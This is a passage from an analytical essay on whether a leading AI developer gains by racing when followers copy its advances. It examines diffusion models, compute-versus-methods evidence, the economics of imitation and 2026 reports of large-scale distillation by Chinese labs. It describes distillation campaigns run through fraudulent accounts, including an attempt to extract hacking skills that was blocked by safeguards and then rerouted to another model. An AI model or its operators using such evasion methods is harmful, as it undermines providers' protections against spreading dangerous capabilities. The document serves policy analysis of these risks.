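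The compute that Chinese developers have gives a rough check on the 80%. In Gan's longer version, where the share is 81%, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. Epoch AI describes Chinese and open-weight developers as having around a tenth of the compute of those at the frontier. On Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, a tenth of the compute gives research at about 32% of the leader's pace. That falls between two of Gan's cases with a stronger follower, so diffusion would supply between 41% and 61% of the follower's progress, and the follower would catch a halted leader in about eight or nine months. This assumes the follower uses its chips as productively as the leader does, which may be too generous, but it suggests that 80% is towards the high end.

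Another problem is that the inputs are estimates of the lead in 2026, but Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Median estimates for that from members of the AI Futures Project fall between 2027 and 2030. The lead and the ease of copying may both be different by then.

### How much a follower can absorb

The equation assumes that diffusion rises in proportion to the gap, without limit, which is a more basic problem that better inputs would not fix. Under this assumption, a follower twice as far behind learns twice as much each month, regardless of how much its engineers and chips can handle.

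A small change to this assumption reverses the result. Suppose the follower can never absorb more each month than it does in the worked example, about 0.8 months' worth of the leader's ordinary progress. At today's gap, the lag is still six months. If the leader halts, the follower still takes twelve months to catch up, because the limit has no effect while the gap is shrinking. But if the leader doubles its speed, the follower can't speed up. It still reaches its ordinary month-30 capability in month 30, so *p* is zero.

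Both versions fit Gan's two inputs perfectly but have completely different implications for racing. Real followers probably fall somewhere between the two. A better model gives its imitators better outputs to train on, which supports the proportional version. But imitators also need compute and time to turn those outputs into a new model, and a faster leader doesn't give them more of either. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

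Evidence from 2026 fits the proportional version somewhat better. When American developers advanced quickly that spring, the gap in points widened, but the measured lag in months changed little. A follower that had reached its limit would have fallen further behind in months too. But other causes could have sped up both sides, and we can't tell from the lags whether the followers' extra speed came from copying.

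### Whether a steady lag shows copying

In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Mahmood (2026) notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He thinks copying explains this steady lag better than original research does, because each Chinese release would come a few months after its developer had distilled an American model. He adds that without distillation, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

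In Gan's equation, a follower that copies settles at a constant lag wherever it starts, while one that relies on its own slower research falls further behind every month. So a constant lag does need an explanation, though the lag has been less regular than Mahmood implies. Epoch AI's figures since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months.

Mahmood's explanation differs slightly from Gan's. If Chinese developers need a fixed six months to turn an American model into one of their own, they trail by six months however fast the leader moves, and *p* is exactly one. If the leader stops, they catch up in six months, not twelve. On his account, racing therefore looks even less useful than on Gan's, and a leader has less time to pause. He recommends closing the leaks rather than slowing down, which makes sense on either account.

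The newsletter AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* offers a milder variant, suggesting that a follower may be months behind because of predictable delays in access and in the training cycle, even if it is no worse at research. On that view, a steady lag reflects how long the process takes and is weak evidence about whose ideas went into the model.

A constant lag can also arise when nobody trains on anybody's outputs. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time as developers find better algorithms and data. A developer with fewer chips can therefore do later what a richer one did earlier. As an illustration, assume that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year, and that every developer's compute grows fivefold a year. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. What a developer can achieve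 then grows as if its compute were rising fifteenfold a year (3 × 5). A follower with one-fifth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once this effective compute has grown fivefold:

ln 5/ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about 7 months

If the follower always has one-fifth as much compute as the leader, it stays seven months behind indefinitely, which is the pattern Mahmood attributes to distillation. Mahmood estimates that all Chinese entities together own about one-fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. That isn't quite the ratio the calculation needs, because it counts a whole country's chips rather than one developer's. Mahmood says China's chips are spread across dozens of organisations, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

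If the follower has one-tenth of the leader's compute, which is closer to Epoch AI's description, the same rates give a lag of about ten months. To trail by only seven, the follower would need to get about twice as much out of each chip as the leader does. Distillation could plausibly make up that difference. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. On these numbers, the follower is behind because it has less compute, and distillation would shorten the lag from about ten months to seven.

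Epoch AI's weak guess is that the capability gap has held steady because the compute gap has. It has too little data on companies' total compute, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. Chan told Congress that distillation does "not fully explain" Chinese progress. He listed it with more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing power abroad as likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close despite export controls. Smuggled and rented chips would help keep the compute gap steady.

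### Shared methods and the falling cost

The alternative still involves some copying, because it assumes that better methods reach the follower as fast as they reach the leader. If the follower had to find every improvement itself and only halved the compute it needed for a given capability each year, its effective compute would grow tenfold a year while the leader's grew fifteenfold. Its lag would rise from about 7 months to 9 after one year and almost 11 after two. A steady lag between developers whose compute grows equally fast therefore suggests that their methods improve equally fast, most likely because many of the methods are the same.

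Some of these shared methods come from the leader and count as diffusion in Gan's sense. Others come from academics or from the followers themselves. DeepSeek, for example, developed a reinforcement learning technique that needs less compute and a memory-saving form of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Epoch AI stresses that compute-rich companies can copy such work too, especially from open models. A common pool of methods would keep the lag steady even if the leader contributed no more to it than anyone else, and the pool would keep growing if the leader slowed down.

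The effect of racing depends on how the leader races. If the leader's compute grows tenfold a year instead of fivefold while methods improve as before, the follower gains nothing from the leader's new chips and reaches each capability on the same date as it otherwise would. The lag grows from about 7 months to 8 after a year and 10.6 after two. The leader might instead discover methods faster, so that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year rather than a third. If these methods spread at once, the follower speeds up as much as the leader does, and the lag eventually settles at 5.7 months. Real racing involves both, since companies use much of their extra compute to run the experiments that lead to new methods.

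The next few years may provide better evidence for distinguishing between these explanations than the steady lag has. Epoch AI expects that American data-centre construction and export controls could widen the compute gap in the near term. If compute is the main reason for the lag, a gap that grew from fivefold to tenfold would lengthen the lag from about seven months to ten at the assumed rates. If followers instead rely mainly on copying, and have the chips to continue, the lag should hardly change.

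## Which parts of an AI advance can be copied, and at what cost

How well a follower can keep up by copying depends on how much of the lead comes from things that spread easily, such as a training method that can be explained in an email, and how much comes from things that don't spread at all, such as a data centre. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1960s. They call it appropriability, meaning how much of the gains from an innovation the innovator can keep.

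### What imitation costs in other industries

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why knowledge is hard to keep from others. Using it does not use it up, and passing it on often costs very little. An inventor who sells it creates a competitor, because the buyer can reproduce it almost for free. Any productive use also reveals part of it, and staff who change employers take it with them. Patents are only a partial barrier, because it is difficult to say where one piece of information ends and another begins. In Arrow's example, someone discovers a metal that resists high heat. A second inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery, but it is hard to imagine a patent law that could make her pay for it.

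Turning knowledge into a competing product is usually expensive, even though the knowledge itself is cheap to pass on. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost in a 1981 study, which Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. The costs included everything needed to reach the market, such as research, factories and marketing. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long.

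Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how, gained from related products, that no patent disclosed. Patents gave limited protection, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

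In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate how effectively different methods protected an innovation from competitors, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
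| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Learning quickly from experience | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products because a firm has to show customers its product but can keep them out of the factory. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can hide how it trained a model more easily than what the model can do.

Copying was rarely quick. In 89 of 129 lines of business, the typical estimate was that copying a major unpatented product would take one to three years. Few firms could copy such a product at all, and the most common estimate was three to five firms.

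The managers also rated a firm's own research the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of licensing it, taking the rival's products apart and hiring its staff. Levin and colleagues cite work by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal on absorptive capacity, the ability to use technology that others developed. Firms build this ability partly through their own research.

Absorptive capacity complicates Gan's equation, which adds a follower's own research to diffusion as if the two were separate. If a follower needs its own research to copy, losing chips or researchers will also slow its copying. Even if 80% of its progress comes from the leader, it couldn't stop its own research and keep that 80%.

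### The innovator's loss and the rival's gain

Economists ask how much of the benefit an innovator keeps, because a firm that expects to keep too little may not invest in research. The argument about racing depends on how much of it one particular rival gets, and the two amounts can be very different.

Losing the profit from an AI advance and arming a rival are separate problems, and solving one may do nothing about the other. If competition forces an American company to sell its model at cost, almost all the gains go to its customers, and the feared rival may be no stronger than before. If a foreign intelligence service instead steals the model and uses it only in secret, the company may not lose a single sale, but the feared rival has the whole model.

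High profits don't show that a lead is secure. Levin and colleagues point out that lead time and experience can keep an innovator profitable even when copying is quick and cheap. Their survey describes typical competitors, but the case for racing depends on whether the feared rival is among the few that can copy. Mansfield's figures cover only legal imitation, so they may overstate the cost of copying for a government willing to steal. Neither study followed a firm that sped up, so neither can show how much imitators speed up when a leader does.

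Teece (1986) argues in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when imitation is easy, the profits often go to the owners of complementary assets rather than to the innovator. These assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from an innovation, such as the sales and service efforts in the survey. In AI the most important one is compute, so a leaked method is worth most to a rival that already has plenty of chips and customers. A large American company that has fallen slightly behind can probably do more with it than a Chinese start-up can.

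*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* argues that an innovator's ability to keep its profits depends mainly on the nature of the technology and the strength of legal protection. Patents and contracts offer little protection against a hostile state, so the nature of the technology matters more here, and it differs between parts of an AI lead.

### The parts of a lead

A model's weights are the easiest part to copy, because a copied file works as well as the original. Some developers publish them, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that a developer can't reverse such a release or control how people use the model afterwards. But when the leader trains a better model, a follower that copied the old one has to obtain the new weights too or build its own model.

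A rival gains less from a model's outputs than it would from the weights, and to learn from those outputs it needs its own model and the compute to train it. The developer can also charge for outputs, watch for misuse and cut off customers. The developer's original training data is easier to protect because customers never see it.

Training methods can spread as soon as someone explains them, so developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that the leading developers' methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery. A follower that learns a method still has to train a model, which Epoch AI estimates takes about three months.

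Practical know-how is harder to write down. Spreading a training run over thousands of chips without leaving many idle is difficult, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer with plenty of compute may still fail to produce a powerful model. Know-how of this kind made some of the products Mansfield studied as expensive to copy as to invent. A follower can hire people who have it or learn it through its own failed attempts, but both are likely to take longer than copying a file.

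Rivals can't copy compute, so they have to buy, build or rent it. If two countries have the same weights and one has five times as many suitable chips, it can run five times as many copies at the same speed. This is a large advantage in automating research or office work, where more copies get more done. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could also use its extra copies for defence. But a few copies may be enough to break into a power company's network, so a shortage of chips limits some dangers much more than others.

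Rivals can't copy a leader's users or revenue either, but they can win them. A leader that has built its model into products people already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software, may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. A cheap, slightly worse imitation could still slow the leader down by taking its customers, because revenue pays for the next generation of chips.

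### How much comes from compute

If performance came mostly from private methods, a leak could remove most of a lead. If it came mostly from compute, a follower with all the leader's methods would still be behind. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the contribution of each from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had the compute used in training and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models. They fitted the equation

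ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a way of expressing the score that has no upper limit. The period term represents methods that spread to everyone. The developer term represents whatever one company consistently does better than others with the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to a single model.

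They estimate *b* at 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing another term by *b* expresses it in powers of ten of compute. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, and 10 to the power 1.41/0.79 is about 60, so Microsoft got as much from one unit of compute as a typical small developer got from 60. For DeepSeek the factor was only 2.3.

At the frontier, however, compute mattered far more than methods. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best in the final period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two:

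- The extra compute added 2.9.
- Shared methods added 0.7.
- The difference between the two companies' own methods added 0.3.
- Effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

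Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared and company-specific methods contributing about equally. When small developers are included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold. A follower can therefore match the leader's older capabilities with far less compute. If those capabilities are already dangerous, the leader's advantage in chips protects people only for a while.

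These results favour compute over copying as the explanation for the steady lag, but they describe an earlier way of building models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. When they added ten of them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important, and nobody has repeated the calculation for 2026 models.

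The results are also weak evidence about the secrets that a racing company would most want to protect. OpenAI's developer term implies about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. The same is true of Anthropic. For both companies, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates of compute. Leaving out the models with such estimates didn't change the main result, but it removed the largest closed models from the comparison.

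The term "secret sauce" can also mislead, because it includes gains from training on a stronger "teacher" model. A follower that distilled a rival's model would look efficient in its own right, because the calculation separates compute from methods but doesn't identify who developed the methods.

Some of a developer's apparent skill may not be a method that anyone could copy. Among models from the same major developer, after allowing for compute and release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. If a company can't reliably repeat its own best result, a rival that steals its instructions may not be able to either. But some of the variation reflects models built for different purposes, for which a general test would be an unfair measure.

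Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared methods brought a total gain of 7.5 times between periods centred about 20 months apart, or a little over threefold a year. This gives some support to the assumption, used earlier to explain a steady lag, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. But the gain wasn't steady, since all of it had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

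### Better methods help both sides

A leaked method helps the follower, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the lead. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which developers buy compute and use their methods to turn it into performance. As chips become cheaper and methods improve, any given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). Any given budget also buys more performance (the "performance effect"). For example, training a program to recognise images in a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone could then afford that level, but developers with large budgets had moved on to better systems.

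Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20, and the leader finds a method that halves the compute needed for any capability. If the method spreads at once, both can do what previously took twice their compute. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of *b*, each gains about 0.24 in log-odds, and the gap between them stays at 0.55. But if some dangerous capability used to take 40 units, the follower, who is the feared actor here, can now reach it and do harm sooner.

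The leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain while others continue to catch up. In other fields a small lead is very valuable. In trading, for example, the trader with the slightly faster program takes the profit. Sometimes being ahead gives little protection. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a weaker model, where a cure may be hard to find even with a much better model.

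Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual and doesn't estimate the size of either effect. It first assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods and that budgets stay fixed. When they relax those assumptions, the leader's advantage grows, because leading developers keep some methods private and have increased their spending faster than others.

The parts of a lead differ most in how quickly they can spread. The speeds below are rough judgements, except for Epoch AI's figure of three months.

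| Part | Can a rival copy it? | How fast? | What must the rival already have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, exactly | As fast as it can transfer the file | Access to the file and compute to run the model |
| Training methods | Yes, once it knows them | About three months to train a model with a known method | Compute and capable researchers |
| Data and outputs | Outputs in part; private data only through a leak or theft | Depends on how much it can collect and train on | Access to the outputs or data, its own model and compute |
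| Practical know-how | Partly, by hiring people or through its own attempts | Slowly | Experienced engineers and a research programme |
| Compute | No; it must buy, build or rent it | At the pace of chip supply and construction | Money, suppliers and electricity |
| Users and revenue | No, but it can win them | As customers switch | A competitive product and compute to serve them |

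## Training on a rival's model outputs

When a company sells access to its best model, some of the customers may be rivals who want to train on the model's outputs, a practice called distillation. An American official told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, premise 2, that much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, is mostly about distillation.

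### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model (the student) writes prompts that require the skill it wants the student to learn, such as finding bugs in a program. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them when available. It then discards wrong or badly written answers and trains the student on the rest.

This training resembles pre-training, except that the text comes from the teacher instead of the internet. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a saved answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

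loss = −ln *p*(the teacher's next token)

averaged over all the tokens in the collection. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 5%, the loss at that point is 3.0. If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7. After billions of tokens the student writes much as the teacher would, often on new problems too.

In the original distillation method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student model learned to match all of the teacher model's probabilities, including those for answers the teacher nearly gave. Companies that sell access to language models don't reveal these probabilities, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A rival sees only the tokens the teacher produced.

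*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers use strong models not only to supply answers but also to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade a student model's work. Reinforcement learning depends on this grading. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has moved a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking anything takes a very capable model. A developer that gets its scores from a rival's model relies on that model's judgement, though the student still has to find the solutions.

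According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student model's capability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and partly on compute.

### Why reinforcement learning made outputs more valuable

A follower can save a lot of money by skipping the leader's trial and error. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. The leader must pay for about 1,000 attempts to get one good solution, but once it has trained a model that solves such problems reliably, a rival can buy a solution for the price of one answer. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study of Chinese papers, Cheung (2026) calls step-by-step reasoning the prize because it is the most expensive capability to build.

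Imitation also makes the student's own reinforcement learning more productive, because a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. If a student solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and tries each problem 16 times, it solves about one problem in 600. If imitation first raises its success rate to 10%, it solves about 81% of the problems with the same 16 tries.

Training on a stronger model's outputs can produce large gains. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to a study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* that the Hindustan Times article cites. That comparison doesn't show what the small model could have learned through its own trial and error. DeepSeek tested this with a larger model of 32 billion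 weights. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, R1, lists the results on a hard mathematics test alongside those of related models.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% |
| 32 billion weights | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |
| 32 billion weights | Imitating R1, then reinforcement learning | 79.7% |
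| DeepSeek's V3, about 20 times larger | Reinforcement learning alone | 71.0% |
| R1, the teacher | DeepSeek's full method | 79.8% |

In the same model, imitation scored more than 25 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. Another developer, Skywork, then trained the student model further with reinforcement learning, and it matched its teacher on this test. But DeepSeek's much larger model reached 71% by reinforcement learning alone, so imitation was not the only way to reach that level, though it was cheaper. DeepSeek was also copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, so an outsider might gain less from imitation.

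In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra concludes from results like these that people exaggerate how much distillation matters. He argues that imitation mostly provides a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. In his view, the hard part is building varied tasks and graders that the student can't fool, and developers have to do this themselves. It is doubtful that they have to do it themselves, because a strong model can help with both. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude models to develop settings for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu, now Z.ai, used them to write tasks and judge answers.

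Compute is a firmer limit. Lambert points out that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the student model has to generate its own. So although reinforcement learning has made each of the leader's outputs more valuable to a follower, it has also increased the compute the follower needs to make full use of them.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese companies had obtained over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and Claude's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million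 to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 3, since it shows a follower starting to learn from an advance within a day of its release. MiniMax still had to train its own model afterwards, and Anthropic didn't report how much the new model's outputs improved it.

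Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave far larger figures. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
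| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Together the five companies account for about 190 million exchanges over five months, nearly twelve times the February total. Alibaba is responsible for almost 80% of them. The totals cover different periods, so they understate DeepSeek's activity, which ran at more than three times Moonshot's daily rate. Better detection may explain some of the rise since February.

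Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The companies saved at least some of these answers for training, but may have used others only to serve the customer.

All the campaigns targeted models on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which it hadn't released to the public. A leader can therefore prevent rivals from training on a new model's outputs for as long as it is willing not to sell the model.

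Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to premise 4, that dangerous capabilities also pass to the follower. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. American government evaluators later judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation.

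Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported such campaigns against their models. On 8 September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities".

In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In one project, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive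 because an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and a Chinese team can keep using the answer.

This evidence doesn't depend on American companies, since the researchers were describing their own work. But many of the projects Reuters describes have little to do with the frontier. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan still used OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model. The Chinese government encourages distillation to give factories small, cheap models, though its documents don't tell companies to distil American ones. Such projects may help Chinese industry a lot while doing very little to shorten the lag at the frontier.

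### The accusers' interests and the replies

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. It also campaigns for tighter chip controls and, according to AI Under Heaven, for Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. In its February post, Anthropic argued that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't show that export controls have failed. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, but outsiders can't inspect them. The reports from OpenAI, Google and the American agencies make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns, but they all come from the American side.

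The Chinese government has called the accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*. An American official told Reuters that in private, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba didn't respond to questions about the Reuters review, and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a separate Reuters request in October.

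Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their gains, Tom's Hardware reports. Their objection leaves open whether they use it at all. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, likewise credited much of Kimi K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

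Others accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. These companies trained their models on internet text they got for free, and they pay experts to write solutions for their models to imitate, which the Zyphra researcher calls distilling from humans. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so doing it can breach their contract, but distillation isn't illegal in itself. These arguments are about whether distillation is fair and don't help settle how much a follower gains from it.

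### From messages to capability

Lambert estimated that the exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, or 150 to 400 billion in total. CNAS compares that total with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. It claims that even a third of the February total would exceed the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude".

That overstates the difference, since a third would be 8 to 21 times as much. The three companies' shares also differed greatly. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 3.75 billion tokens, fewer than it used for R1. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He took MiniMax's and Moonshot's collections more seriously. His own team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

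At the same rates, the exchanges in the September report come to between 2 and 5 trillion tokens, but that total is a poor measure of how much training material the companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean outputs it had already collected. Lambert adds that a developer may use a great many tokens to produce a few good ones, and that researchers have often seen training on a teacher model's answers make a student model worse. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies involved, concede in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed".

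To measure the effect of distillation, researchers could train a Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that nobody outside the companies can do this, because outsiders lack the original model and its data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The indirect evidence of distillation is ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than in abstract puzzles, as one would expect if scientific and software skills are easier to distil. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had chosen to work on useful skills first. Some Chinese models also write like American ones, and occasionally call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. Distillation could cause this, but so could ordinary pre-training, because the internet now contains a lot of text that American models wrote.

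CNAS also argues that the companies are competent and face fierce competition, so running such large campaigns for no benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is persuasive, but it shows only that the benefit is greater than the cost, and buying answers is cheap compared with building a data centre.

ByteDance's experience gives a little more evidence of how much distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He gave no figure, and the company may have been slipping for other reasons too, but he had little reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision.

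Anthropic's research suggests that training a model on fewer exchanges than the companies collected can still improve it significantly. Anthropic also found that a model trained this way can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a leader couldn't keep dangerous skills from followers just by blocking questions about them. Anthropic gave no figures for either finding.

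### How far behind China would be without distillation

The Hindustan Times article puts the present gap at three to six months. It also reports an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation, but it doesn't explain how he arrived at this. ChinaTalk describes the method behind a very similar estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

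IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it expects this to give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses the little evidence available, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lag of about 6.5 months is close to the measured one.

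A sixteenfold compute advantage equals a 13-month lead only if developers' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows about thirteenfold a year. This is close to the fifteenfold growth assumed earlier. At that rate, recovering half of the lead is equivalent to giving the follower four times as much compute.

The result depends heavily on the size of the compute gap. With a tenfold gap, which is closer to Epoch AI's description, the same growth rate gives an expected lead of about 11 months, and distillation would need to explain only about four of those months. With a fivefold gap, the expected lead is under eight months, and distillation would explain about one. The R1 experiments don't show which estimate is right, because they used small student models that learned from their own company's model. The good match with the measured lag is therefore weaker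 support than it seems.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, is more cautious. In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that distillation "clearly provides a boost" but that several other factors are at least as important, including the real inventiveness of Chinese scientists. She also said that the size of the boost is unclear from public evidence.

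Toner bases her argument on how developers build models, not on a calculation. Developers need algorithms, data and hardware, and she finds that distillation mainly helps with data. It can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it can't supply a whole model. When she testified, the public total was still 16 million exchanges. The September figures make a substantial benefit more likely, but they don't show that distillation matters more than chips or researchers.

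Khan and Toner could both be right. A Chinese developer 13 months behind would still be building models close to the world's best from about a year earlier, using its own engineers and chips and whatever it could learn from published research. Distillation could halve the remaining lag and still contribute less to the developer's overall ability than any of those three.

Premise 3 concerns what happens when the leader speeds up, which neither estimate covers. Suppose the leader doubles its compute. At IFP's implied growth rate, it reaches each capability about 3.3 months sooner. If distillation always recovers half of the lead, the follower reaches each capability about 1.6 months sooner, so its gain as a share of the leader's, *p*, is 0.5. If distillation is instead worth a fixed fourfold increase in compute, the follower gains no time and *p* is zero. Premise 3 requires *p* to be above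 0.5, so even distillation on the scale that IFP estimates wouldn't establish it unless other channels also contributed.

### Company defences and their cost

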